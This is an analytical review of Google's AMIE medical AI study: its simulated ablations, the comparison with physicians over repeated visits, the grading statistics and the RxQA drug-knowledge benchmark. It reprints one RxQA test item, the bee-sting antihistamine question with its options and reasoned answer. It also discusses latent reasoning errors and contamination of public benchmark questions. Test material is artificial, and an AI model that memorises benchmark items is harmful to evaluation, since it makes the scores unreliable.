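The team responded by repeating the whole study in simulation. They tested three models (plain Gemini 1.5 Flash, the fine-tuned version and the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash) with four levels of structure, from a basic instruction to the full system with both agents. Each of the 12 combinations completed 300 visits with simulated patients across all 100 scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Flash played the patient and graded the results. The table gives the percentage of visits it rated favourably on five of the 25 criteria.

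| Criterion | 1.5 Flash, basic | 1.5 Flash, full structure | Fine-tuned 1.5 Flash, full structure (AMIE as studied) | 2.5 Flash, basic | 2.5 Flash, full structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about family history | 64 | 85 | 90 | 95 | 97 |
| Names the probable diagnosis | 88 | 91 | 92 | 96 | 95 |
| Plan is appropriate | 78 | 79 | 72 | 95 | 94 |
| Monitors and adjusts the plan | 67 | 82 | 73 | 91 | 96 |
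| Knows the illness | 68 | 80 | 71 | 95 | 98 |

The structure clearly helped the older model. For example, plain 1.5 Flash rose from 67% to 82% on monitoring and adjusting the plan. Fine-tuning made AMIE better at taking a history, but with the full structure in place, plain 1.5 Flash scored higher than the fine-tuned version on 18 of the 25 criteria, including all nine for management reasoning, the subject of the paper. AMIE as studied scored lower on the appropriateness of the plan than plain 1.5 Flash given only a basic instruction.

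The authors acknowledge the trade-off and suggest that fine-tuning may have made the model worse at following new instructions. Another reason could be the removal of training conversations in which the doctor prescribed. They defend their choice by arguing that a study with patient actors needed good conversation. That is reasonable for the study as a whole, but it means fine-tuning probably did not produce AMIE's skill at management.

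The newer model made the largest difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash with a basic instruction beat AMIE as studied on 24 of the 25 criteria, and adding the full structure improved its results only slightly. The size of this lead is uncertain because Gemini 2.5 Flash also did the grading and may have favoured its own work. That bias cannot easily explain why the structure helped the old model so much more than the new one. The grading also left out the use of guidelines, which is the main purpose of the Mx Agent.

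A multiple-choice test of drug knowledge gave a similar result. When given the relevant drug label, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered 74.7% of the questions based on American labels. A version of AMIE rebuilt on the same model scored 76.3%, even though it had to find the label itself. The team could not run models from other companies through the simulated consultations because its licence for the scenario materials did not allow it.

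The referee asked whether newer base models had already replaced AMIE. In reply, Palepu and colleagues toned down their claims and added a discussion of the results. They now say the tests cast doubt on the need for some of the fine-tuning and the multi-agent structure as base models improve, and they present their evaluation method as the lasting contribution. Another referee concluded that the gains appeared to come mainly from progress in base models. The simulation supports that view, though a small trial with human graders would have made the evidence much stronger. There is still good reason to keep some of the structure, because traceable citations make it easier for a doctor to check a plan.

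### Errors in the reasoning

Before each plan, the Mx Agent writes out an analysis, which the team calls a reasoning trace. In one published trace, for a patient with depression who takes the antidepressant escitalopram, the agent wrote that AMIE should teach the patient the emergency symptoms of heart attack and stroke. A referee pointed out that this made no sense for the patient. The authors agreed, but noted that the advice did not appear in the final plan, so they described it as a latent reasoning error.

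The referee then asked how often such errors occur and how often they lead to a wrong answer. Palepu and colleagues did not know. They replied that finding out would require experts to read at least 1,200 long traces, about four for each of the 300 visits, which was beyond the scope of the study. They added this limitation to the paper's discussion and left the question to future research.

Reading every trace would have taken a lot of work, but the team could have estimated the error rate to within about ten percentage points from a random sample of 100. They could also have made a rough first estimate of how many errors reach the plan, which matters more for patients.

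The referee was not satisfied and argued that faulty reasoning that sometimes leads to a right answer will also sometimes lead to a wrong one. The design of the Mx Agent makes this plausible, because the model writes the plan directly after the analysis, with the analysis in its context. The specialists' grades cover mistakes that reached the final plans in the 100 scenarios, but not how close AMIE came to making others or whether the same faults would do more harm in less tidy cases. Another referee thought it was enough for the paper to point out the problem, because nobody can yet remove all reasoning errors from language models.

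### Access to the code and the model

Google has not released AMIE's code, its model weights (the numbers that training produces) or most of its training data. The team cited commercial reasons for withholding the weights and data. It published the instructions for both agents and the templates for their output, and argued that others could build a similar system on an open model. Researchers who did so still could not check the results of the system that Google tested.

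The referees got password access to AMIE during the review. One found it slow and said it asked many questions, like a medical student who could not yet work towards a diagnosis. Palepu and colleagues blamed the delays on shared research servers. They accepted that AMIE's questioning can differ from an experienced doctor's, but replied that patient actors and specialists had preferred its conversations without knowing which were AMIE's.

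The same referee asked to see the scenarios and conversations, arguing that nobody could judge the results without them. The team first supplied two complete cases and, for the rest, a list of conditions and guidelines. When the referee objected again in the next round, the team agreed to release all 120 scenarios with AMIE's responses. Other researchers can use them to look for errors the graders missed and to test newer models on the same cases.

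## AMIE against 21 primary care physicians over several visits

Gemini graded most of the tests that Google's team used to design AMIE. The team ran the main comparison with physicians in November 2024, with people playing the patients and specialists grading the results.

### Scenarios and visits

Clinicians in Canada prepared 50 scenarios, and clinicians in India prepared another 50. The 100 scenarios fall into five equal groups: heart and circulation, breathing, digestion, women's health and urology, and the nervous system and joints. The supplementary information of Saab and colleagues lists 50 conditions with two scenarios for each. Many of the conditions are common in primary care, such as asthma, high blood pressure and migraine. One scenario in each pair is harder because the patient gives inconsistent information, has several diseases at once, or both.

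Every scenario has one correct diagnosis and draws on one guideline from NICE and one from BMJ Best Practice. It also includes a reference plan for each visit.

The same actor had three visits with AMIE and three with a physician, who also stayed the same for all three visits. Each side held 300 consultations in total. The visits were usually about two days apart and always at least 24 hours apart, but everyone acted as if the longer interval in the scenario had passed.

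New symptoms and test results arrived on schedule, even if nobody had ordered the tests. *Detailed view of two sample scenarios* (2026), a supplement to the AMIE paper, includes a case of rheumatoid arthritis, a disease in which the immune system attacks the joints. If the doctor didn't order blood tests and X-rays at the first visit, the suggested explanation is that the patient grew worried and had them done in an emergency department. By the third visit, she is taking methotrexate and prednisone, regardless of what the doctor prescribed. AMIE and the physician therefore started each visit with the same facts, which makes the visits easy to compare.

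### The physicians and what they could consult

Eleven of the 21 physicians worked in Canada and ten in India. All were board-certified, with between 3 and 25 years of experience after residency. The median was 9 years overall, 11 years in Canada, and 5.5 years in India. If they divided the scenarios equally, each handled about five.

One referee asked whether the physicians could take notes, since AMIE's software stores a patient summary between visits. The team replied in the *Peer Review File* that the physicians could, and that the chat window also showed full transcripts of earlier visits. The physicians had access to the same 627 guidelines as AMIE and could read them for as long as they liked after each chat. They therefore had access to all the information AMIE had, but AMIE could use more of it because it reads about six full guidelines in under two minutes, and few doctors would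 read hundreds of pages for one patient.

After each visit, AMIE and the physician filled in the same questionnaire. It asked for up to ten possible diagnoses, the most relevant guidelines and a plan. It also asked about other acceptable plans, costs, side effects, the patient's prospects with and without treatment, and whether the patient needed a video call or an in-person visit.

### The graders and their criteria

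The preprint used ten specialists and one grade per case. After a referee asked whether different graders agreed, the team collected three grades per case from 30 specialists, half in India and half in North America, and used the middle grade. Each specialist graded both AMIE and the physician on a case and could see all three visits. The specialists had practised on the 20 development scenarios.

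The team matched graders to scenarios by region and specialty. The North American graders had a median of 12 years' experience, but the Indian graders had only 5, slightly less than the Indian physicians they graded. The specialties did not always match closely. The graders included neurologists but no rheumatologists, so neurologists presumably graded the cases of rheumatoid arthritis and knee arthritis.

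The specialists did not know which plan came from AMIE, but they could probably guess. In the rheumatoid arthritis case, the physician listed tests by their abbreviations, while AMIE wrote full sentences that gave reasons and used the patient's first name. A specialist who sees ten pairs like this will notice that one plan is usually long and the other short. Asking the specialists to guess which plan was AMIE's would be a simple check on the blinding.

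Fifteen criteria measured the quality of the plans, with five for the plan as a whole, five for tests and five for treatments. Six of the fifteen concerned guidelines. Nine had yes-or-no answers, and the rest used four- or five-point scales, on which the top two grades counted as favourable.

The team made a new rubric, Management Reasoning Empirical Key Features (MXEKF), to assess management reasoning. It uses ten of the twelve features that Cook and colleagues had identified earlier, including choosing among several defensible plans, weighing the patient's preferences, and monitoring and adjusting treatment. The team left out knowledge of the local care system, which differs from place to place, and the mental "scripts" that doctors follow, which it could not collect from the physicians. Specialists graded all ten features from poor to excellent, and actors graded seven. The actors also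 answered a patient questionnaire from the UK's General Medical Council, which covers such things as whether the doctor was polite and put them at ease.

### Results by visit

The table gives the percentage of plans that the specialists graded favourably, with AMIE first and the physicians second. An asterisk marks a difference that was still statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The figures are the revised ones from the *Peer Review File*, based on three grades per case.

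| Criterion | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whole plan** | | | |
| Appropriate overall | 95 / 72* | 96 / 80* | 98 / 81* |
| Free of significant error | 96 / 90 | 96 / 91 | 98 / 89* |
| Appropriate follow-up | 100 / 100 | 100 / 97 | 99 / 95 |
| Applicable guidelines selected | 91 / 87 | 92 / 94 | 91 / 92 |
| No unjustified conflict with guidelines | 88 / 81 | 86 / 82 | 85 / 83 |
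| **Tests** | | | |
| Appropriate tests recommended | 83 / 72 | 94 / 75* | 92 / 79* |
| Inappropriate tests avoided | 91 / 82 | 91 / 86 | 88 / 90 |
| Precise enough | 98 / 87* | 99 / 82* | 98 / 82* |
| Aligned with guidelines | 91 / 77* | 94 / 76* | 93 / 82* |
| Refers to guidelines | 100 / 94 | 99 / 88* | 98 / 90 |
| **Treatments** | | | |
| Appropriate treatments recommended | 87 / 66* | 90 / 62* | 94 / 71* |
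| Inappropriate treatments avoided | 97 / 90 | 99 / 91* | 98 / 92 |
| Precise enough | 96 / 62* | 95 / 65* | 95 / 67* |
| Aligned with guidelines | 91 / 78* | 93 / 75* | 97 / 79* |
| Refers to guidelines | 100 / 92* | 100 / 91* | 100 / 86* |

AMIE scored higher than the physicians in 41 of the 45 comparisons, tied in one and scored lower in three. All 26 significant differences favoured AMIE. The largest was in the precision of treatments at the first visit, where 96% of AMIE's plans passed, compared with 62% of the physicians' plans.

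The physicians scored one or two points higher than AMIE in choosing guidelines at the second and third visits and in avoiding inappropriate tests at the third. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, but they suggest a drawback to AMIE's thoroughness, since about one in ten of its plans included a test the graders considered inappropriate. In a coeliac disease case that the team published in full, AMIE ordered a stool fat test. The team's own reviewers could not find the test in the guidelines AMIE cited and thought it might not be routine.

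Significant errors probably matter most to a patient. At the three visits, the graders found them in 10, 9 and 11 of the physicians' 100 plans per visit, compared with 4, 4 and 2 of AMIE's. Only the difference at the third visit was statistically significant, so the evidence that AMIE's plans are safer is weaker than the evidence that they are more precise.

AMIE's lead did not grow consistently from visit to visit, as it should have if its main strength were keeping track of a patient over time. Its lead fell from 23 points to 17 in overall appropriateness and from 34 to 28 in the precision of treatments. For appropriate treatments, the lead rose from 21 points to 28, then fell to 23. However, the physicians could reread the earlier transcripts, so the study was not a very hard test of memory.

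Palepu and colleagues compared AMIE's grades on the management rubric with the physicians' for each feature, visit and type of grader, making 51 comparisons. In the typical comparison, AMIE received the higher grade in 42% of cases and the physician in 8%; the other 50% were ties or had a missing grade. These figures come from the preprint, so the specialist grades come from one grader per case.

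The actors rated AMIE at least as highly as the physicians on every question, and higher on most, including listening, explaining the illness and showing empathy. As the physicians got to know the patient, the share of cases in which they received the higher grade for communication and shared decisions rose from visit to visit, while AMIE's share stayed high.

Specialists judged AMIE's and the physicians' lists of possible diagnoses to be equally appropriate. In the same group's 2025 study, AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate. The equal ratings suggest that the physicians usually understood what was wrong with the patient, and that their plans scored lower because of what they decided to do about it or how they wrote it down.

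### What "non-inferior" meant

Saab and colleagues describe AMIE as non-inferior to the physicians in management reasoning. Such a claim normally requires a non-inferiority margin, but there is none in the preprint's statistical methods or in the fuller account in the peer review file. The team used McNemar's test, as the Dresden team did for MIRA. That test is designed to detect a difference, and failing to find one does not establish that AMIE is no worse than the physicians.

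The published counts are detailed enough to check the claim against possible margins. For each criterion, let *b* be the number of cases in which only AMIE's plan was favourable, *c* the number in which only the physician's was, and *n* the total. The difference and its approximate 95% range are:

(*b* − *c*)/*n* ± 1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*

For avoiding inappropriate tests at the third visit, *b* is 7, *c* is 9 and *n* is 100, so AMIE was 2 points worse, with a range from 9.8 points worse to 5.8 points better. The lower end of this range is the lowest of all 45, so AMIE would have passed every comparison with a margin of 10 points, though only just. With a margin of 5 points, it would have failed four: this one, the choice of guidelines at the second and third visits, and conflict with guidelines at the third.

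The graders rated AMIE's plans as a whole better than the physicians' plans, a stronger result than "non-inferior" suggests. AMIE led in overall appropriateness by 23 points at the first visit (range 14 to 32), 16 at the second (7 to 25) and 17 at the third (9 to 25). Nature Asia also described the result cautiously in its press summary, which said that AMIE performed as well as real physicians in management reasoning.

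The cautious wording dates from the preprint, in which AMIE's lead was smaller. With one grader per case, 88% of AMIE's first-visit plans and 74% of the physicians' were appropriate overall, and the differences at later visits were not significant. Using the middle of three grades prevents one harsh grader from failing a plan, which tends to raise an already high pass rate. This could partly explain AMIE's rise from 88% to 95%, but not the physicians' slight fall to 72%. The results evidently depend partly on who does the grading.

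### Forty-five tests and an impossible p-value

A referee worried about the number of comparisons. Even if AMIE and the physicians were equally good, 45 tests at the usual threshold of 0.05 could produce about two significant results by chance. The team had corrected for this with a method that controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. The method multiplies the smallest p-value by 45, the second smallest by 45/2, the third by 45/3, and so on.

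This correction leaves the 26 significant results in the table. The Holm correction, which the Dresden team used for MIRA, is stricter and would leave 16. These include all three visits for overall appropriateness, appropriate treatments and precision of treatments, so the main findings hold under either correction. The 26 results are not independent, because they come from the same patients, physicians and plans. For example, a physician who writes a vague plan can lose marks on several criteria.

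The same referee noticed an odd p-value in the preprint. AMIE's follow-up advice was appropriate in 100% of first visits and the physicians' in 98%, yet the p-value for this difference was below 0.001. With only two disagreements, McNemar's test gives 2 × (1/2)² = 0.5, which is far from significant.

The team traced the mistake to a software function that mishandled the table of counts when AMIE had no unfavourable grades. At the second visit, for example, AMIE and the physicians both gave appropriate follow-up advice in 97 cases, and only AMIE did in the other three. The correct p-value is 0.25, but in the peer review file the software's value was 1.26 × 10⁻²⁹, which equals 2 × (1/2)⁹⁷. The software had apparently counted the 97 cases in which both gave appropriate advice as cases in which only one did.

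The error affected five of the 45 statistical tests. After the team fixed it, the results for follow-up advice at the second visit and for references to testing guidelines at the first were no longer significant. The other three, all on references to treatment guidelines, stayed significant. The error's effects were therefore minor, but it had been public in the preprint until a referee questioned a number that looked wrong.

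### Agreement between the graders

To measure agreement, Saab and colleagues asked whether the three specialists gave the same answer to one question: was AMIE at least as good as the physician? They used Randolph's kappa, which for a yes-or-no question is:

κ = 2 × (share of grader pairs who agree) − 1

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that pairs agree only half the time. Kappa exceeded 0.8, which the team calls almost perfect agreement, on 41 of 46 criteria. The lowest value was 0.67, for the overall use of guidelines.

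These values are less impressive than they look, because a tie counts as a "yes". In the preprint, the physician received the higher grade, which counts as a "no", in only about 8% of cases on a typical feature of the management rubric. If two graders each answered "no" in a random 8% of cases, they would agree in 0.92² + 0.08² = 85% of cases, giving a kappa of 0.71. The team calls a kappa that high substantial agreement, but these graders would have no shared view of which plans were worse. The team chose this kappa because "no" answers were so rare, and other common measures do behave badly when that happens. Agreement on the grades themselves would have been more informative, since it would show whether specialists share a standard for a good plan.

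The kappa of 1.00 for recommending appropriate tests is also hard to reconcile with the results. It means that the three graders almost never differed. But in 12 cases across the three visits, only the physician's plan received a favourable median grade. For both figures to be right, all three graders would have had to prefer the physician in practically all of those cases, and no grader could have done so in more than about one other. That is possible but unlikely, so the team may have counted grades differently in the two analyses.

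A referee was also concerned that nobody outside the team had validated the management rubric. The team agreed that it lacked validation, pointed out that the paper calls it a pilot, and hoped that the figures on agreement between graders would help readers judge it. But graders may agree on a score that has little to do with how patients fare, so these figures cannot settle the objection. Features such as "acting as patient teacher and salesperson" also favour whoever explains more, and AMIE's training encouraged long, warm replies. The findings on precision and appropriate treatment do not depend on this rubric, so they are more reliable than the preference figures.

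### UK guidelines for doctors in Canada and India

Another referee asked whether it was fair to grade Canadian and Indian physicians against British guidelines. The team replied that other countries also use or adapt these guidelines, and that the physicians had unlimited time to consult them after each chat. The team acknowledged in the paper that the physicians may not have known the guidelines well from daily practice.

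Having time to read helps doctors find a recommendation, but it does not remove their habit of following another one. When the questionnaire asked about other acceptable plans in the rheumatoid arthritis case, the physician answered, "Rheumatoid Arthritis Canada Guidelines. All are similar." A doctor who thinks so has little reason to study the British version closely. Across the study, the physicians selected applicable guidelines about as often as AMIE, but their treatments matched the guidelines in only 75% to 79% of cases, compared with 91% to 97% for AMIE.

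Some of those departures may have been appropriate local practice, which the study cannot distinguish from mistakes. For example, the first-choice antibiotic for an infection can differ between countries because resistance differs.

AMIE would still lead without the six guideline criteria, however. Sixteen of the 27 comparisons on the other nine criteria significantly favour AMIE. The objection therefore mainly weakens the claim that AMIE is better at following guidelines. It may also weaken the claim that AMIE writes better plans, because the cases were built around British guidance. Repeating the study with Canadian guidelines for Canadian physicians would settle how much this matters, and the team encourages such work.

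### The rheumatoid arthritis transcript

The most serious objection concerned the physicians in the comparison group, because outperforming them would mean little if they had done unusually badly. A referee read the two full cases that the team supplied and found the physician in the rheumatoid arthritis case "highly questionable" and unlike a real doctor. The referee showed the transcript to other physicians, who shared the concern.

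The patient is a 53-year-old accountant who has had pain in her fingers and feet for four months. The physician asks about bowel trouble, fever and rashes, then about family history and other medical problems. In the next message, the physician proposes testing for rheumatoid arthritis and lists the tests. The physician does not ask which joints hurt, whether they swell, or whether they are stiff in the morning, although these are central clues. When the patient writes that she hopes it is nothing serious, the physician replies that it could be many things and lists five diseases.

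AMIE asks where the pain is, what it feels like, what makes it worse, and whether there is stiffness or swelling. It also tells the patient that her worry is understandable. A grader judging only the conversation would have good reason to prefer AMIE.

The medical decisions were much closer. AMIE and the physician both put rheumatoid arthritis first on their lists of possible diagnoses, and both ordered the main blood tests for it and X-rays of the hands and feet. The physician added liver and kidney tests. AMIE planned an early referral to a rheumatologist, while the physician told the patient that a referral would depend on the results.

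The physician also asked about kidney problems, stomach ulcers and allergies before advising her to continue ibuprofen, a painkiller that can harm the stomach and kidneys. AMIE gave the same advice at that visit without asking about any of these, but it recommended limiting the dose. Neither asked whether she smoked, although she had smoked for 30 years. In *Detailed view of two sample scenarios*, the team lists smoking among the things AMIE should have asked about, and says AMIE used more technical terms than the physician.

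The team told the referee that it had picked the two cases to show strengths and weaknesses on each side, and that specialists, like the referee, had graded this physician lower than the one in the coeliac case. It also argued that physicians vary in real practice too, and that consistency is a key difference between AI and humans.

The last argument is partly reasonable. An average over real doctors should include some weak consultations, and a system that avoids them has a real advantage. But the argument assumes that the variation in the study resembles the variation in a clinic, which the referee doubted.

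The specialists judged 28 of the physicians' 100 first-visit plans inappropriate overall. If each physician handled no more than five scenarios, at least six of the 21 wrote such a plan, so one or two poor physicians cannot explain the result. This is an advantage over the MIRA study, in which four specialists supplied all the answers for the main comparison. The result could still have a cause that affected most of the physicians, such as the unfamiliar format or a lack of effort on a long questionnaire about an invented patient.

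Outsiders cannot investigate this further because the team released the scenarios and AMIE's responses but not the physicians' responses. Including those would have required new agreements with more than 20 clinicians. Researchers therefore have only the two published cases from which to judge the physicians AMIE outperformed. The referee eventually accepted the omission and called the release an excellent contribution.

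The scenario writers also wrote a reference plan for every visit. Specialists could grade these blind alongside AMIE's and the physicians' plans to find out how a careful human plan scores on the same scale. If the reference plans scored around 95%, the physicians in the study probably fell short of what careful doctors can do. If they scored around 75%, the graders may just prefer the way AMIE writes.

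### What typed chat did to the physicians

The team suggests that the physician in the rheumatoid arthritis case may have seemed abrupt because the typed chat was unfamiliar. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), Google's preprint of the first AMIE study, introduced the format and had already warned that the study did not represent usual practice in medicine or telemedicine.

Typing slows a doctor down and removes tone of voice, so a brief question that sounds friendly in person can look curt on a screen. At one point in the rheumatoid arthritis chat, the patient's answer breaks off mid-word and the physician moves on to the next question. AMIE loses nothing in this format, because the team trained it for written conversation. The actors' ratings of empathy and listening are therefore the weakest evidence of how AMIE and the physicians would compare in a consulting room.

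The chat format is a weaker explanation for the difference in plans, because the physicians wrote their plans after the conversation, with no time limit and the guidelines at hand. Their diagnoses were as good as AMIE's, so they had usually learned enough from the patient to recognise the disease. The effort of writing probably matters more. In the rheumatoid arthritis case, the physician's treatment entry after the first visit was a line of drug classes to consider once the results arrived, followed by a referral. AMIE's entry was four paragraphs long and included advice on safe use of ibuprofen, exercise and a follow-up date.

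Graders would understandably call the second version more precise. But in a clinic, a doctor who prescribes a drug has to enter its name and dose, even if the notes are brief. Part of AMIE's 34-point lead in the precision of treatments may therefore come from details the physicians knew but didn't write down. Requiring both sides to complete a prescription form would help distinguish unwritten details from gaps in knowledge. The lead of more than 20 points in recommending appropriate treatments is harder to explain this way, although a plan that leaves out an obvious treatment would lose marks there too.

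The referee who disliked the rheumatoid arthritis transcript also compared AMIE's many questions to a medical student's. The grading scheme rewards that thoroughness, with separate marks for asking about symptoms, past illness, family history and medicines. An experienced doctor who skips a question because the answer would not change the plan can lose a mark, even though skipping it in a busy clinic would save time for the next patient.

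## The RxQA test of drug knowledge

Specialists may have graded AMIE's plans higher partly because AMIE wrote more than the physicians. Google's team also used RxQA, a set of 600 multiple-choice questions about medicines, where writing style could not affect the score. Each question has four options and one correct answer, so guessing would score about 25%. Palepu and colleagues reported that AMIE did better than primary care physicians on the questions pharmacists had rated as harder, and found no significant difference on the easier ones.

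### How the team made the questions

Half of the questions come from OpenFDA, a public source of US drug labels, and half from the British National Formulary (BNF), a standard UK reference book on medicines. A drug label is the official text for prescribers, with doses, interactions, side effects and warnings about who should not take the drug. Saab and colleagues used 300 common drugs and 500 others picked at random for the American half, and 1,748 drugs for the British half. They expected the British questions to be harder because a smaller share of the drugs would be familiar.

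Gemini 1.5 Flash, the model underlying AMIE, drafted five short questions and three long ones from each label. It wrote the short ones directly from the text. For the long ones, it listed difficulties an expert pharmacist should know about, invented patients whose illnesses or other medicines raised them, and wrote a question about each patient. In the American half, the team could add the labels of up to two other drugs mentioned in the first label, so that a question could test an interaction.

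The same model screened the drafts and removed questions that were unclear, had the wrong answer marked as correct, or had more than one good answer. It then answered the remaining questions with and without the label. The team kept only those that Gemini got right with the label and wrong without it, and drew 100 short and 200 long questions at random for each country.

Four board-certified pharmacists in each country then revised the questions, with one pharmacist per question. They could rewrite the question and all four options, and they chose the correct answer without knowing which one Gemini had marked. They also rated each question as trivial, easy, medium, hard or impossible. The team counted trivial and easy questions as lower difficulty (282 questions) and the rest as higher difficulty (318).

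In one published question, a 68-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department after a bee sting. She has hives, swelling and dizziness, and her blood pressure is low, at 90/60. She already takes medicines for allergies, diabetes and high blood pressure. The question asks for the best first dose and route of diphenhydramine, an antihistamine:

- A: 25 mg into a muscle
- B: 50 mg into a vein over one minute
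- C: 25 mg into a vein over five minutes
- D: 10 mg by mouth

US labels for injectable diphenhydramine generally advise injecting no more than 25 mg a minute into a vein, which rules out B. A dose by mouth would be small and slow to act. C is probably the best answer, because a drug works fastest when injected into a vein, but the label also allows the dose in A. Choosing between A and C therefore takes some judgement, even with the label.

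### The scores

Three primary care physicians in each country answered the questions, first from memory and then with the relevant label. AMIE also answered with and without reference text, but it had to find the right label itself. For this test, its Mx Agent, which writes care plans, could search the two drug references.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The lead is how many more questions AMIE got right.

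| Questions | Reference text | Physicians | AMIE | AMIE's lead | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier (282) | No | 46.5 (40.6–52.3) | 52.8 (47.0–58.7) | 18 | 0.147 |
| Easier (282) | Yes | 67.4 (61.9–72.8) | 73.8 (68.6–78.9) | 18 | 0.071 |
| Harder (318) | No | 41.5 (36.1–46.9) | 50.6 (45.1–56.1) | 29 | 0.013 |
| Harder (318) | Yes | 47.8 (42.3–53.3) | 57.9 (52.4–63.3) | 32 | 0.003 |
| All (600) | No | 43.8 (39.9–47.8) | 51.7 (47.7–55.7) | 47 | 0.006 |
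| All (600) | Yes | 57.0 (53.0–61.0) | 65.3 (61.5–69.1) | 50 | 0.0006 |

The p-values come from McNemar's test with the false discovery rate correction, as in the comparison of care plans. For harder questions with reference text, the preprint's text gives a p-value below 0.001, but the supplementary table gives 0.003. The result is significant with either value. The value in the text may be the one for all 600 questions, given by mistake.

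Only six physicians supplied the human answers, which creates a larger uncertainty. As in the MIRA comparison, the p-values do not account for how much doctors differ from one another. The results are good evidence that AMIE beat these six physicians, but one or two weak performances among them could explain much of its lead.

### Whether AMIE's advantage depends on difficulty

Nature Asia summarised the result as AMIE outperforming physicians "on difficult cases". The cases were exam questions, and the contrast with easier ones is weaker than it sounds. With reference text, AMIE led by 10.1 percentage points on harder questions and by 6.4 on easier ones. One lead was statistically significant and the other narrowly missed, but that does not show that the leads differ. The relevant figure is the gap between them, which is 3.7 points. Its 95% margin of error can be estimated from the four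 scores *p* and the number of questions *n* behind each:

1.96 × √(sum of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* over the four scores) ≈ 10.8 points

This slightly overstates the margin of error because it ignores that AMIE and the physicians answered the same questions. Even so, a gap of 3.7 points could easily be due to chance. The simplest reading is that AMIE was about eight points better overall, and that the team had too few questions to tell whether difficulty made any difference.

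With the label, physicians and AMIE each gained 59 correct answers on easier questions, so the counts do not support the idea that physicians catch up on these questions by looking up the answer. On harder questions, physicians gained 20 correct answers and AMIE gained 23.

Question difficulty affected scores much more when the label was available. From memory, the physicians scored only five points lower on harder questions than on easier ones, and AMIE two points lower. With the label, the physicians scored 20 points lower on the harder questions and AMIE 16 points lower. The pharmacists probably rated a question as easy when the label answered it directly, and as harder when the reader had to weigh several facts about the patient. Even the easy questions were difficult to answer from memory because the team had kept only questions that Gemini could not answer without the label.

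The results by country also count against the idea that AMIE's advantage is greatest on hard material. Everyone scored lower on the British questions, as the team had expected, but AMIE's lead there was only 15 questions without reference text and 18 with it, compared with 32 in both settings on the American half. Different physicians answered each half, so the difference in AMIE's lead could be due to the physicians, the drugs or both.

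### The model that wrote the questions

A referee asked whether Gemini 1.5 Flash might tend to write questions that it can answer itself. If so, AMIE would have an unfair advantage, since it runs on the same model. The referee also asked why the team had chosen the same model to write the questions and whether the team had tried others.

Palepu and colleagues called the concern valid. They said that they could not use competitors' models for legal reasons, and that the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro had produced questions of similar quality and style. They pointed out that they had removed every question Gemini could answer from memory, that pharmacists had chosen the answers independently, and that the long questions were produced in several steps.

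The team removed questions that Gemini could answer from memory, which worked against AMIE in the test without reference text. They also removed questions that Gemini got wrong when given the drug label, which favoured AMIE in the test with the label. AMIE's 47-question lead without reference text is therefore the more convincing of its two leads, because the first filter should have lowered its score.

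The pharmacists' revisions seem to have weakened the filter considerably. The team had selected only questions that Gemini 1.5 Flash got wrong without the label and right with it. On the finished American half, the model scored 48.1% without the label and 69.0% with it. Some of the change may be luck, but much of it probably reflects rewritten questions and new answers. This supports the team's claim that the pharmacists did more than approve Gemini's work.

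The team also tested other models. Licence terms barred it from sending the British questions to other companies' services, so the table covers only the 300 American questions. Every model except AMIE received the relevant drug label with each question, while AMIE searched for the labels itself.

| | Without label (%) | With label (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 48.3 | 61.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 48.1 | 69.0 |
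| AMIE as studied | 59.0 | 72.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.7 | 71.9 |
| OpenAI o3 | 70.1 | 76.5 |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | 71.7 | 76.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.1 | 74.7 |
| AMIE rebuilt on Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.0 | 76.3 |

Palepu and colleagues argued that the test does not necessarily favour Gemini models, since DeepSeek-V3, o3 and GPT-5 all beat Gemini 1.5 Flash, and GPT-5 with the label equalled the rebuilt AMIE. Beating Gemini 1.5 Flash proves little, because a much stronger model could do so even on a test that favoured Gemini. The comparison with physicians matters more here. Three models from other companies also outscored them, so AMIE's lead over the physicians can't simply be the result of Gemini answering its own questions.

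The referee found the evidence reasonable and dropped the objection. A broader objection remains, that questions any language model writes from a drug label may suit language models better than doctors. Pharmacists could test this by writing a hundred questions based on problems they have met at work.

### Newer models and a possible ceiling

Google has since used RxQA to test its "AI co-clinician", a later research system meant to work under a doctor's supervision. The system scored 73.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with web search scored 72.7%, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's "AI co-clinician" beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests* (May 2026). The article describes a 600-question test, but its figures for physicians come from the American half. If the models also answered only those 300 questions, their scores differed by two questions, which is effectively a tie.

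Neither system beat the scores that o3 and GPT-5 had reached when given the label. Finding the right document is harder than being given it, which may explain the small difference. But several strong models scored close to 75%, which suggests that the remaining questions are flawed. Only one pharmacist set each answer, and Palepu and colleagues acknowledge that pharmacists may disagree. If a tenth of the official answers were debatable, even a perfect test-taker would lose marks. The harder group also includes any question rated "impossible".

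The Decoder reported that when Google asked the questions without answer options, the co-clinician's answers received a quality score of 95.0% and GPT-5.4's received 90.9%. A quality score can give credit for a partly correct answer, so it is not directly comparable with the share of correct choices. But the increase over the multiple-choice scores is consistent with the idea that some of the models' losses come from the options or the official answers. A second pharmacist could answer the questions that all the leading models miss, without seeing the first pharmacist's choices. If the second pharmacist often agreed with the models, the official answers would need correcting.

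The newer models have also changed what RxQA measures. The team regards it mainly as a test of finding and using drug information. Access to the drug label raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score by 21 points but Gemini 2.5 Pro's by less than two. A model that already knows most of what the label contains gains little from reading it, so a high score no longer shows that a system looks things up well. That skill matters when a label changes after the model's training.

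Anyone can check the American questions, because the team released all 300 during peer review. Google's licence does not allow it to publish the British half, but it gave those questions to the BNF, and researchers can request them from the BNF. Because the American questions and answers are public, future models may be trained on them. The scores from May 2026 show no sudden rise that would suggest this has happened, but the British half will be the safer test from now on.

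### What the score means for prescribing

A test-taker can answer the bee sting question correctly without knowing how to treat the woman safely. Her symptoms and low blood pressure suggest anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction that should be treated first with adrenaline. None of the four options includes adrenaline, and the correct answer is a dose of an antihistamine.

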